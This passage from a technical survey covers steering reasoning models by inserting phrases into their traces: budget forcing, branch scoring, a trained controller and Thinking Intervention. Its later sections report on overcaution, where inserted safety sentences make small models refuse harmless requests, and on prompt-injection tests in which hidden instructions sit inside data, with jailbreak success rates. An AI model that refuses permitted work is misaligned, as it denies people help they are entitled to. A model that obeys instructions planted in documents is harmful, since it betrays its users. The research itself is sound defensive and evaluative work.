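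A reviewer of the llama.cpp change pointed to a different solution, which Nvidia uses for Nemotron Nano V2. When the budget runs out, the software waits up to 500 more tokens for a line break before it closes the trace. This avoids a cut in mid-sentence without adding any words. Gradually raising the probability of the end-of-thinking marker seems to work less well. According to pwilkin, people who tried it found that the increase had no effect until it was large enough to force a stop.

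Earlier warnings may also help. *Benchmarking MindControl* describes a tool for llama.cpp that combines an introductory message with a soft and a hard warning. With Qwen3.6-27B, the tool halved the tokens used on LiveCodeBench without lowering the score, though accuracy on very hard problems still fell under tight budgets.

### Why adding and blocking "Wait" can both help

Researchers have reported higher accuracy from adding "Wait" and from blocking it, but the two methods act on different parts of the reasoning. Budget forcing adds the word only when the model is about to stop, while NoWait blocks it throughout the trace and still lets the model check its work in other words. A model could benefit from one more check at the end of a short trace and also lose no accuracy when the twentieth check in a long one is removed.

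The usual length of the trace explains some of the difference. Adding "Wait" helped R1-Distill-1.5B on GSM8K, where its traces averaged only 385 tokens before the addition. Qwen3-4B used 2,381 tokens on problems from the same test, and ConciseHint removed half of them with almost no loss of accuracy.

But a long trace isn't necessarily wasteful. The distilled Qwen3 models used 14,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem on AIME25, and blocking the reflection words lowered their scores by 13 to 17 points. On AMC23, where their traces were about half as long, the largest drop was three points. A model's first attempts are wrong more often on hard questions, so there are more errors for it to catch when it checks its work.

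The results also depend on the model, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the test conditions. R1-Distill-7B lost eight points on AIME24 when Wang and colleagues blocked its reflection words. In the AlphaOne experiments, adding "wait" helped the same model on that test only when a forced ending followed. The model seems to need its reflection words on these problems, but it also needs enough tokens to finish.

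As with AlphaOne, part of a method's gain can come from a tight output limit. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) found that 78% to 100% of unmodified responses were unfinished at a limit of 1,024 tokens. Xiang and colleagues tested their early-exit method on MATH500 with limits from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. It beat the unmodified model at every limit except 16,000 tokens.

Even a high token limit can have this effect if a few traces never end. Wang and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and marked unfinished responses wrong. With NoWait, Phi4-Reasoning-Plus gained six points on AMC23, and its average output fell from 6,366 tokens to 4,524. If 6% of the original responses had looped until the limit, and NoWait had brought them to a correct answer at an ordinary length, that alone would explain the whole gain in accuracy and about 1,700 of the 1,842 tokens saved. It is uncertain whether this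 happened, but if it did, NoWait helped by breaking loops and not by improving the reasoning on other problems.

An operator can choose between these methods by running the unmodified model with a generous limit and reading its wrong answers. If most of them are unfinished, a closing message is the best first step. If they come from short, finished traces, adding one "Wait" is worth testing. If the model is usually right but takes too long, a brevity prompt is the simplest option to try first, followed by hints or an early exit. Blocking reflection words, as NoWait does, is riskiest on hard questions, so it is best tested on those first. NoWait also can't currently be combined with DEER, because DEER is triggered by the words that NoWait removes.

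## Choosing the next step from several phrases

The methods above apply one policy, such as adding checks, blocking them or asking for brevity, to a whole trace. But a check that helps after a difficult calculation is wasted after the third confirmation of an answer, so choosing a phrase for each step could work better. Yang and colleagues' Test-time Prompt Intervention generates several versions of the next step, each starting with a different phrase, and keeps the one with the highest score. Xia and colleagues instead trained a second model to write the opening phrase of every step.

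### Kinds of reasoning step

These are the six kinds of step that Yang and colleagues distinguish.

| Kind | What the model does | Typical opening |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | Continues the current line of reasoning | "Next", "Then" |
| Summary | Gathers earlier results | "Putting it together" |
| Exploration | Tries a new hypothesis or approach | "Alternatively" |
| Verification | Checks a recent step | "Wait" |
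| Backtracking | Returns to an earlier point after a mistake | – |
| Conclusion | Gives the answer | "Final Answer" |

To decide which kinds to encourage, they compared right and wrong answers from Qwen3-8B. They counted a step as verification if it contained a phrase such as "wait", "let me check" or "double-check". Wrong answers contained 12.5 times as many verification steps as right ones on MATH-500, and 6.6 times as many on GPQA.

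These ratios don't show that checking causes errors, because hard problems lead to more mistakes and also give the model more reason to check its work. A model that can't find the answer also writes a longer trace, with more steps of every kind. Comparing several traces for the same question would remove the effect of difficulty.

Yang and colleagues deleted the checks, along with any step that contained an answer, from finished traces. The model then wrote a conclusion from what was left, and its accuracy rose. But if a check had caught a mistake, the later steps already included the correction. The experiment therefore suggests that the model doesn't need to reread its checks, but doesn't show that it could have skipped making them.

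Another weakness of keyword labels is that they often mark behaviours the model doesn't repeat when rerun from the same text. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 541 places where keywords had marked the start of a behaviour such as checking, and the behaviour failed to reappear at 93.3% of them. A "Wait" at a particular point is therefore often an accident of sampling, and doesn't show that the problem called for a check there.

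The opening word predicts the kind of step that follows. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) had another model label the steps in traces from R1-Distill-1.5B. It consistently labelled steps that opened with "Wait" as reflection, and usually labelled those that opened with "Then" as plain statements. However, if the labelling model saw the opening word, it may have relied on that word to choose the label.

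Inserted phrases don't always produce the intended behaviour. *ThinkPilot* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) opened R1-Distill-7B's reasoning traces with phrases meant to prompt a particular behaviour, and had three other models vote on whether it appeared. The phrases worked more than 80% of the time for planning, but only about 50% to 70% of the time for expressing uncertainty.

### When to intervene

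The trigger in Test-time Prompt Intervention is a paragraph break at which the next token has high entropy:

`H = −Σ p(y) · log p(y)`.

The software uses the four most probable tokens and intervenes if `H` is above 0.3. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 91% for one token and 9% for another put `H` just above that threshold. The prompt also includes instructions to separate steps with blank lines and keep each to about 100 tokens, so the breaks come fairly regularly.

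Yang and colleagues justify the threshold by comparing the forced step with what the model would have done by itself. If `Q(a)` is the expected value of taking step `a`, and `p(a)` is the model's probability of taking it, then

`gain = Q(forced step) − Σ p(a) · Q(a)`.

When the model is almost certain to take one step, the sum is close to the value of that step. Forcing a different step then helps only if the likely one is wrong, and Yang and colleagues assume it is usually right. Forcing a good step gains more when several steps are about equally likely, because the sum then averages the values of good and bad steps.

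Forcing a phrase can go wrong when entropy is low, as one of their examples shows. The model had to find the perimeter of a regular hexagon made of six triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. It was about to continue with "So", at a probability of almost 1, and calculate the length of a side. When the researchers forced a summary phrase instead, the model went back over the geometry without summarising anything.

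The threshold misses mistakes the model makes confidently. It also relies on entropy, which measures uncertainty about words and may not reflect uncertainty about what to do. For example, entropy is high when "So" and "Therefore" are about equally likely, even if both lead to the same calculation.

### Opening and scoring the branches

When the software intervenes, it generates the model's own next step alongside alternatives called branches. One branch always opens with "Okay, moving on." Another, which the software uses less often, opens with "So, putting it all together". An operator can also add a branch that opens with "Wait, let me verify." or one that goes straight to the final answer.

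The software scores each branch on two measures. The first is perplexity, which is low when the model finds the text predictable. For a step `S` with `n` tokens,

`PPL(S) = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(y_t))`.

Perplexity alone would favour repetition, because a model finds it easy to predict text that it has already written. The second measure, which Yang and colleagues call reasoning depth, is meant to counter this. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and the software can turn the values at an intermediate layer into a provisional prediction. Reasoning depth is the average difference between these provisional predictions, `q`, and the final one, `p`:

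`R(S) = (1/n) · Σ_t (1/|L|) · Σ_l JSD(p_t, q_l,t)`.

Here `L` is the set of chosen layers, and `JSD` is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ more. The idea is that a model's prediction settles early when it is copying text but keeps changing until the last layers when it is calculating. Yang and colleagues describe the chosen layers as early, but in Qwen3-8B they are layers 26, 30 and 34 out of 36. They support the measure with example passages and a geometric argument, which is thin evidence that it captures depth of reasoning.

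The combined score is

`score(S) = α · Norm(1/PPL(S)) + (1 − α) · Norm(R(S))`,

with `α` set to 0.6. `Norm` puts the two measures on a common scale. The following example uses invented numbers and normalises each measure by dividing it by the total for both candidates.

| Invented example | Model's own step, another check | Step after "Okay, moving on." |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.05 | 1.25 |
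| 1/PPL, normalised | 0.543 | 0.457 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning depth, normalised | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Score | 0.6 × 0.543 + 0.4 × 0.333 = 0.459 | 0.6 × 0.457 + 0.4 × 0.667 = 0.541 |

The check is more predictable, but the second candidate wins because of its depth. Yang and colleagues don't specify how they normalise, and the choice of method can reverse the result. If the better candidate on each measure got a 1 and the worse one a 0, the check would win by 0.6 to 0.4.

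In one example from the paper, Qwen3-8B had to find the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. At step 15, it was about to test small cubes one by one. The branch that began "Okay, moving on." scored highest, gave the correct answer of 27 and ended the reasoning trace.

### Results of branching

The table shows average accuracy over six tests of mathematics and science, with output length as a percentage of the unmodified model's.

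| Model | Unmodified | NoWait | DEER | Prompt intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-14B | 71.1% | 70.3% (58.4%) | 71.6% (65.0%) | 72.9% (50.4%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 73.3% (80.9%) | 74.0% (69.4%) | 74.3% (40.5%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.5% | 74.6% (79.6%) | 75.5% (65.6%) | 75.8% (50.2%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.1% | 77.3% (84.4%) | 77.4% (70.1%) | 77.6% (47.4%) |

Prompt intervention gave the shortest responses and the highest average accuracy for all four models. Responses were much shorter on every test, but the gains in accuracy were uneven. For the three Qwen3 models, about half or more of the average gain came from OlympiadBench, where Qwen3-8B rose from 60.3% to 65.5%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 0.5 points on GPQA and 0.9 on Minerva Math.

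The output limit probably explains much of the OlympiadBench gain. Yang and colleagues stopped responses at 16,384 tokens, and the unmodified Qwen3-8B averaged 9,414 tokens per response on that test, so many of its responses may have been cut off. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Xia and colleagues found that the same unmodified model scored 67.7% on OlympiadBench's mathematics problems, which is higher than the score with prompt intervention.

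Budget forcing follows a fixed pattern, with a check at the end. Yang and colleagues also tried other fixed patterns on Qwen3-4B, such as opening every step with a progression phrase or combining progression with checks or summaries. These shortened responses to easy problems but lowered accuracy on hard ones, where the right next step is harder to plan in advance.

The hallucination tests used R1-Distill-14B and two sets of questions. GSM-NoOp adds an irrelevant detail with a misleading number to grade-school math problems, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. Accuracy on GSM-NoOp rose from 82.5% to 85.0%, while the average response shrank from 1,998 tokens to 677. On TruthfulQA, the version with a verification branch did best, raising the two scores from 56.0% to 59.1% and from 70.2% to 74.3%, but it used almost as many tokens as the unmodified model. Both tests use questions with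 known answers, so they don't measure how often the model would invent facts in open-ended writing.

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time, using Qwen3-8B and the six original tests.

| Version | Average accuracy | Output length |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 74.5% | 100% |
| Full method | 75.8% | 50.2% |
| Branches at every paragraph break | 75.4% | 48.3% |
| No reasoning-depth score | 74.4% | 50.6% |
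| Different progression and summary phrases | 75.5% | 48.8% |
| Verification branch added | 74.9% | 55.1% |
| Conclusion branch added | 71.0% | 33.0% |

Without the depth score, the method saves just as many tokens but no longer raises accuracy. An operator who can read token probabilities but not the model's inner layers could therefore still shorten its responses. The exact phrases mattered little, perhaps because the software can reject a branch that turns out badly.

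The conclusion branch is risky on hard questions. It raised accuracy on AMC23 from 89.4% to 91.3%, but lowered it on GPQA from 58.6% to 46.5%. An answer may score well because it is predictable, even if the model hasn't reasoned enough to support it.

### The cost of discarded branches

The lengths above include only the text the software keeps. Yang and colleagues also counted the discarded branches for Qwen3-8B. On GPQA, the software kept 44% as many tokens as the unmodified model produced, but generated 77% as many. On MATH-500, it kept 58% and generated 90%.

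The average time per question fell from 715 to 339 seconds on GPQA and from 278 to 209 on MATH-500. Generating branches in parallel helps a single user because the graphics processor has spare capacity. A busy server has less, so its savings will probably be closer to the 23% and 10% reductions in generated tokens. Yang and colleagues' theoretical estimate of a 62.5% saving counts only the computation used for attention, so it is a poor estimate of the total saving.

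### A controller that writes the opening phrase

Xia and colleagues avoid generating branches that are later discarded by choosing the phrase before the model writes the step. In their method, Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering (ACTS), a controller with 4 billion parameters guides a separate frozen model, the reasoner. The user sets a budget of `B` thinking tokens.

Before step `t`, the controller reads the state, which consists of the question, all earlier steps, its own earlier choices, and the share of the budget left after each one. It then takes an action

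`a_t = (u_t, p_t)`,

where `u_t` is a strategy and `p_t` is a short opening phrase that the controller writes itself. The seven strategies are understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarize and conclude. For example, it might choose "check" and write "Wait, let me verify". The reasoner sees only the phrase, at the end of its trace, and continues from there to the next paragraph break. The remaining budget becomes

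`b_t = b_(t−1) − length(z_t)/B`,

where `z_t` is the new step, including the phrase. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, a step of 200 tokens lowers the remaining share by two percentage points. The trace ends when the controller chooses "conclude" or the reasoner closes it.

To train the controller, Xia and colleagues started with 7,500 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Another model labelled each step with a strategy and copied out its opening phrase, and the controller learned to predict both. Reinforcement learning followed, with R1-Distill-7B as the reasoner. The reward depended on the share of the budget left at the end, `b_T`, which is negative if the reasoner overspent:

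- for a correct answer, `R = 1 + 0.5 · min(b_T, 0)`
- for a wrong answer, `R = −0.5 · |b_T|`

A correct answer that goes 40% over budget earns 0.8, and a wrong answer that leaves 60% of the budget unused earns −0.3. A margin of 10% around the budget carries no penalty. The penalty for wrong answers under budget discourages the controller from stopping early. Without it, the controller used only about 5,550 of nearly 10,000 budgeted tokens on AIME24, and the reasoner's accuracy was 46.7% instead of 60.0%.

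The table shows accuracy before and after adding the controller, with the change in total tokens.

| Test | R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.6% → 82.8% (−53%) | 92.6% → 85.2% (−57%) | 97.2% → 95.2% (−37%) |
| AIME24 | 28.0% → 36.7% (−38%) | 51.3% → 60.0% (−37%) | 76.0% → 73.3% (−25%) |
| AMC | 63.1% → 65.1% (−53%) | 83.1% → 79.8% (−43%) | 89.2% → 86.7% (−20%) |
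| OlympiadBench | 42.5% → 45.9% (−64%) | 59.6% → 58.1% (−51%) | 67.7% → 66.5% (−27%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 18.2% → 30.1% (−59%) | 38.9% → 46.8% (−48%) | 58.8% → 58.6% (−32%) |

The controller always saves tokens, but only the weakest reasoner usually becomes more accurate. Qwen3-8B loses a little accuracy on every test. The 7B model loses 7.4 points on MATH-500, partly because its budget is only 1,580 tokens. The 1.5B model has 3,021 tokens on the same test and loses less than a point.

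The gain on AIME24 looks larger partly because the researchers chose the token budget by trying several on the test itself. The 7B model's accuracy was 51.3% with about 7,500 tokens, 60.0% with 10,000 and 58.0% with 12,500, and the main table reports the 60.0%. They ran the 30 problems five times, so the gain over the unmodified model is 13 more correct responses out of 150.

The GPQA gains start from weak baselines. The unmodified 1.5B model scored 18.2%, which is worse than guessing. It also scored worse than guessing in the DEER experiments. Li and colleagues measured 39.4% for the same unmodified model, which is higher than its score with the controller.

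In one published example, the controller kept R1-Distill-7B from abandoning a correct answer. The task was to find the smallest multiple of 450 that contains only zeros and ones. Without the controller, the model found the right number, 11,111,111,100, but then miscounted the digits of a smaller candidate and switched to it, using 11,178 tokens in total. With the controller, it checked the right number and finished in 1,948 tokens.

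Both the strategy and the wording seem to matter. Xia and colleagues tested this on AIME24 with a controller that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. With a budget of about 10,000 tokens, the 7B model scored 56.7%. Replacing the controller's wording with the most common phrase for each strategy lowered this to 49.3%, and choosing strategies at random lowered it to 41.3%. Small differences on this test could be due to chance, but choosing strategies at random also made the reasoner exceed its budget, using more than 12,500 tokens when the budget was 2,499.

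Running a second model offsets part of the computation saved. Xia and colleagues estimate that the controller and reasoner together use about 74% of the original computation for the 7B and 8B models, but about 99% for the 1.5B model, because the controller is larger than that reasoner. The estimate counts the tokens each model generates, but not the computation needed to process the other's text. The largest reasoner they tested has 8 billion parameters. The controller would add proportionally less computation to a larger reasoner, if it still worked with one.

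### Other automatic selectors

Ling and colleagues choose an opening word without writing a whole step for each candidate. At each paragraph break, the software tries words such as "Wait", "So" and "Then" and gives each a score

`S(o) = potential(h, o) + λ · progress(h_o)`,

where `h` stands for the model's internal values before the word `o` and `h_o` for those after it. Two very small trained components supply the terms. The first imitates a larger model's preferences among the words, and the second estimates how much of the solution is complete. A higher `λ` favours shorter reasoning. The software then draws a word at random, with higher-scoring words more likely.

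This raised average accuracy on four tests by 4.0 points for R1-Distill-1.5B and 3.5 for the 7B model, and shortened their output by about 22%. However, responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, which again favours a method that finishes sooner. In a separate experiment on OlympiadBench, where unmodified responses averaged 8,765 tokens, accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, but output fell by more than half.

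Li and colleagues search for one good opening phrase before the model is used. A language model writes candidate phrases, the software tests each on the task, and the language model combines and rewrites the best ones over several rounds. With the resulting phrases, R1-Distill-1.5B's average accuracy on four tests rose from 53.9% to 57.1%, and its output became 34% shorter. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 0.1 points, and its output became 14.5% shorter. The phrase adds almost no computation to each response, but it can't adapt to what the model writes later.

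*SAT* (2026) instead inserts tags that the system prompt has already explained. It uses a set of rules to estimate the difficulty of the current step, then inserts a tag for fast, normal, slow or skipped reasoning. The skip tag means that more detail is unlikely to help, so the model should summarise, make a reasonable guess and answer. Because the prompt defines the tags, this method depends less on the model's learned responses to words like "Wait" and more on how well the model follows instructions.

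### Choosing between the approaches

The approaches differ most in what they cost to prepare and run, and in how much of the strategy the user decides.

| Approach | Preparation | Extra cost per response | Access needed | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | Writing the rules | Almost none | Stopping and resuming the trace | Every phrase and its position |
| Searched opening phrase (Li and colleagues) | Many trial runs | Almost none | The trace's opening words | The goal of the search |
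| Scored branches (Yang and colleagues) | Choosing phrases and thresholds | About 1.6 to 1.8 tokens generated for each one kept | Token probabilities and inner layers | The list of phrases |
| Scored opening words (Ling and colleagues) | Training two small components | A brief test of each word | Inner layers | The list of words and the weight on brevity |
| Trained controller (Xia and colleagues) | Labelling traces and training a model | A second model running alongside | Stopping and resuming the trace | The token budget |

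A fixed pattern suits an operator who knows which steps a kind of problem needs, such as a form that always needs the same checks in the same order. Scored branches can adapt to varied questions without training, but they need the deepest access to the model. The controller needs only the text of the trace, so an operator could attach it to any reasoner that allows edits. Its log also records which strategy it chose at each step, although the user can't directly choose the strategy.

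The published results don't show which approach works best, because the groups used different token limits and Xia and colleagues did not test their controller against scored branches. An operator deciding between them should compare them at the same total compute, including the compute used to generate discarded branches and to run the controller.

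## Inserting instructions into the reasoning

The phrases described so far specify what kind of step a model should take next, regardless of the question. An operator can also insert a sentence about the task itself, such as a rule the answer must follow. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* tests this on format rules, conflicting instructions and unsafe requests. The inserted sentences helped on all three, but an ordinary reminder in the prompt often gave much of the same improvement.

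### How Thinking Intervention works

The method is a function that reads the question `x` and the unfinished trace `r`:

```
intervene(x, r) = NO_INTERVENE    if the trace needs no change
                  r_new           if it does
```

If the function returns `NO_INTERVENE`, the model generates its next token as usual. Otherwise, `r_new` replaces the whole unfinished trace, and the model continues from the end of `r_new`. The function can therefore rewrite or delete earlier reasoning as well as add to it.

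The researchers mostly used a simpler form, in which the software appends a prepared sentence `v` when the trace so far ends with a trigger string, so that `r_new = [r, v]`. If the trigger is the marker that opens the trace, the sentence comes first in the reasoning. If it is a word like "wait" or "Hmm", the sentence comes at a change of direction. If it is the end-of-thinking marker, the sentence comes at the end, and the software has to hold the marker back to keep the sentence out of the answer.

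Suppose a user asks for a travel itinerary without any commas. The researchers had GPT-4o pick out the rule and write a reminder, "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." Adding "I should" to the front turns the reminder into a sentence the model might have written in its own trace. This gives four variants to compare:

| Variant | User's message | Start of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | The request | The model's own words |
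| Plain prompt with insertion | The request | "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." |
| Reminder | The request and the reminder | The model's own words |
| Reminder with insertion | The request and the reminder | "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." |

The request already contains the rule, so every variant includes it at least once. Comparing the second row with the third shows whether repeating the rule works better inside the trace than in the prompt.

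### Following format rules

IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The researchers counted a response as correct only if it followed every rule in its prompt.

| Model | Plain prompt | With insertion | Reminder | Reminder with insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 55.08% | 60.99% | 60.99% | 62.85% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 70.43% | 75.42% | 72.83% | 74.31% |
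| R1-Distill-32B | 70.43% | 77.08% | 75.23% | 77.63% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.30% | 82.26% | 81.33% | 82.44% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.56% | 65.43% | 62.85% | 66.17% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 79.85% | 80.41% | 82.07% | 82.44% |

In the paper's main text, the first four models gain 5.74, 4.99, 6.65 and 2.96 points over the plain prompt. In the full results, the 7B model gains 5.91 points.

Most of this improvement comes from repeating the rule. Averaged over the six models, the insertion raised scores by 5.0 points and the reminder by 3.9. The two tied on the 7B model, and the reminder did better on the 70B model. QwQ's 0.93-point advantage from the insertion amounts to five prompts.

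The plain-prompt scores may also be artificially low, because the researchers used greedy decoding, which can send reasoning models into loops. Li and colleagues, who developed the ThinkPilot search for opening phrases, used random sampling and measured 75.4% for the unmodified R1-Distill-32B and 82.0% for QwQ. Those scores are only 1.7 and 0.3 points below the ones with an inserted sentence. The comparison is rough, because Li and colleagues tested on 80% of the prompts, and sampling might have raised the scores with insertion too.

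Repeating a rule inside the reasoning may help because reasoning draws the model's attention away from it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, asked models to reason step by step before answering, and IFEval scores fell for 13 of 14. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. The responses showed that reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, but often led models to plan the content and neglect a word limit. It also led them to add explanations that broke a rule, for example by using commas in a task that banned them. Training a classifier to decide when to reason brought Llama-3-8B back up to 69.7%. For simple format rules, switching off the reasoning may work as well as inserting a sentence into it.

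Reasoning sometimes makes models better at following rules. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to suggest only peer-reviewed journal articles. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 broke this rule in 74.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 66.0%. Reasoning improved compliance, but other kinds of errors also changed.

An inserted instruction can also shorten the trace. On MATH500, opening R1-Distill-14B's reasoning with a sentence that included "I need to solve it without thinking too much" cut the trace from 3,281 tokens to 2,494. A similar reminder in the prompt cut it to 2,836, and both together cut it to 2,043, with accuracy staying within a point. With QwQ, the reminder alone shortened the trace more than the insertion alone did.

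### Deciding which instructions count

Models often work on documents that contain instructions, such as a web page with an instruction to click a link. A model summarising the page should treat the instruction as part of the text and not follow it. The SEP test measures whether models do this by putting the task and the data in separate labelled blocks and hiding an unrelated instruction in the data. In one example, the task is to interpret a statute, and the data includes a request to say what a book is mainly made of.

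Robustness is the share of responses that do not contain the answer to the hidden instruction. The researchers drew 500 of the test's 9,160 examples. They inserted a sentence telling the model to follow everything in the task block and nothing in the data block.

| Model | Plain prompt | With insertion | Reminder | Reminder with insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
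| R1-Distill-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 34.8% | 50.2% | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 31.4% | 36.2% | 43.4% |

The insertion barely changed performance on ordinary tasks. GPT-4o-mini graded responses to the same tasks with the hidden instruction removed. With the insertion, R1-Distill-32B's score rose from 81.76% to 82.02% under the plain prompt and fell from 81.16% to 80.90% under the prompt with the reminder. The researchers also moved the unrelated instruction into the task block, where the model should obey it. R1-Distill-32B obeyed it 91.6% of the time with the insertion and 92.8% without, so the insertion did not simply make the model ignore odd requests.

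For R1-Distill-32B, the insertion added 20 points to what the reminder achieved, a much larger effect than on IFEval. Part of that gain could come from repeating the rule. A second reminder in the prompt would have been a useful control.

The scores also depend on the model's ability. The 7B model looks the most robust with the plain prompt, but the researchers suggest this is because it often fails to carry out the hidden instruction properly. Even in the best result, R1-Distill-32B still answers about a third of the hidden instructions, so an operator who handles untrusted documents also needs other protection.

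### Refusing unsafe requests

XSTest checks whether a model refuses 200 unsafe requests and answers 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. With a plain prompt, the R1-Distill models answered nearly all the safe requests but refused fewer than 20% of the unsafe ones.

The researchers began the trace with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." This raised the refusal rate for unsafe requests by about 40 points in the R1-Distill models and by about 10 in QwQ, which was safer to begin with. Compliance with safe requests fell by less than two points in the 14B and 32B models, but by more in the 7B model. When the insertion was combined with a prompt that put safety ahead of helpfulness, R1-Distill-32B refused about 75% of unsafe requests and complied with about 95% of safe ones.

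On SORRY-Bench, which has 450 unsafe requests in 45 categories, refusals rose by 10 to 25 points for the R1-Distill models. That test has no safe requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Li and colleagues later tried the same sentence on XSTest and found a much larger drawback. They compared it with sentences from their own search and also tested each model on mathematics.

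| Model and opening sentence | Safe requests answered | Unsafe requests refused | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B, none | 100.0% | 45.0% | 89.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B, "honest assistant" | 34.5% | 85.6% | 79.6% |
| R1-Distill-7B, searched | 98.0% | 67.5% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 98.0% | 62.5% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, "honest assistant" | 62.5% | 81.9% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, searched | 91.5% | 82.5% | 92.8% |
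| R1-Distill-32B, none | 100.0% | 55.0% | 92.0% |
| R1-Distill-32B, "honest assistant" | 95.0% | 75.6% | 89.4% |
| R1-Distill-32B, searched | 100.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |

The two groups' set-ups clearly differ, since the unmodified models refuse far more here than in the original experiment. Qwen3-8B's 46.4% on MATH500 is also suspicious, because the same model scored 82.3% when Li and colleagues made it skip its reasoning. Either the inserted sentence did something worse than make the model cautious, or the test had a fault. Even so, both groups found that the smallest R1-Distill model became too ready to refuse. An operator who inserts a safety sentence should test it on harmless requests and ordinary work, especially with a small model.

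One way to reduce that drawback is to insert the sentence only when the reasoning looks unsafe. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had a second model score each reasoning step for safety. When a step scored too low, the software discarded it, inserted "Wait, think safely" and generated another. They tested this on six models that reason about images, using jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safety training. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 63.33% to 5.74% for LlamaV-o1 on one test, and from 69.07% to 5.65% for R1-Onevision on another. Accuracy on mathematics problems with images barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%.

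The wording mattered a lot. Ghosal and colleagues chose among short corrective phrases suggested by GPT-4, using 500 samples from the same four benchmarks they used for testing. "Wait, think safely" raised the next step above the safety threshold, but "Wait, think again" did not, perhaps because it doesn't suggest that safety is the problem. Two alternative steps were enough to reach the threshold with the safety phrase, while even the best of 20 stayed below it without any phrase.

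### Where to put the sentence and how to word it

Thinking Intervention worked best at the start of the reasoning trace. With an insertion there and a reminder in the prompt, R1-Distill-32B refused about 70% of XSTest's unsafe requests and answered about 96% of the safe ones. With later insertions, it refused about 50% of the unsafe requests and answered nearly 98% of the safe ones. On SORRY-Bench, inserting in the middle or at the end lowered refusals by 10 to 20 points. The researchers suggest that a model is harder to redirect once it has reasoned for a long time in the wrong direction. Ghosal and colleagues likewise found that intervening in only the first one to three steps was usually enough.

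A longer sentence that told the model to check whether the request was dangerous raised refusals of unsafe requests by about 10 points, but lowered compliance with safe ones by more than 10. Changing "I am" to "You are" made little difference, which is some evidence that an operator's sentence doesn't have to match the model's style exactly, although the comparison included only R1-Distill-32B. In one trace, the model continued in the second person for a sentence, "You can't comply with this request", and then went back to "I".

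The researchers also tried the more general form of the method, in which a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrote the trace to make it safer. On XSTest, rewriting beat the fixed sentence only with the plain prompt. On SORRY-Bench, the fixed sentence did better with all four prompts, by less than three points. Rewriting also takes much more computation, so there is little reason to prefer it for a rule that fits in one sentence.

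### Searching for an opening sentence

ThinkPilot's search, described in the previous section, can also be used to find sentences that improve instruction following. With these sentences, R1-Distill-32B's IFEval score rose from 75.4% to 81.8%, and QwQ's from 82.0% to 83.6%. The newer Qwen3-8B gained only 0.4 points. All three improved more on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, where QwQ went from 35.6% to 47.5%.

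The search didn't depend much on a good starting point. Li and colleagues started it with vague sentences, such as "Address the issue methodically", and R1-Distill-32B scored 73.9% on IFEval in the first round, slightly below the unmodified model. After four rounds it reached 81.5%, almost the same score as in a search that began with better sentences. But the kind of behaviour the sentences encouraged mattered. When the search used only behaviours that were rare among the best sentences for instruction following, QwQ's score fell from 35.6% to 30.6%.

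The winning sentences don't have to mention any rule. One that raised R1-Distill-7B's IFEval score was an instruction to avoid hesitation and "just focus on the task and execute confidently." Li and colleagues print such sentences with the end-of-thinking marker after them. If the tests also included the marker, some of the gain on format rules may have come from skipping the reasoning.

Searching for a better opening may improve mathematics scores only slightly. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested 500 two-token openings on Olmo-3-7B. With the best one, the model scored 78.4% on MATH-500, compared with 76.6% with a paragraph break alone. When a random token followed the break, the score fell to between 33.3% and 47.1%.

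A better controlled experiment tested whether the meaning of an inserted sentence matters or only its presence. When someone says "some students passed", listeners usually infer that not all of them did. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, found that most open reasoning models make this inference less often after thinking. They tried to restore the inference by beginning the trace with a sentence about the speaker's intended meaning. For comparison, they used two other sentences of equal length, one calling for careful reasoning and the other for a check of what the words strictly imply. The percentages show how often each model inferred "not all".

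| Model | No thinking | Ordinary thinking | "Careful reasoning" sentence | "Strict meaning" sentence | "Speaker's intent" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.5% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.4% | 15.4% | 10.3% | 9.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7% | 1.3% | 11.5% | 5.1% | 44.9% |

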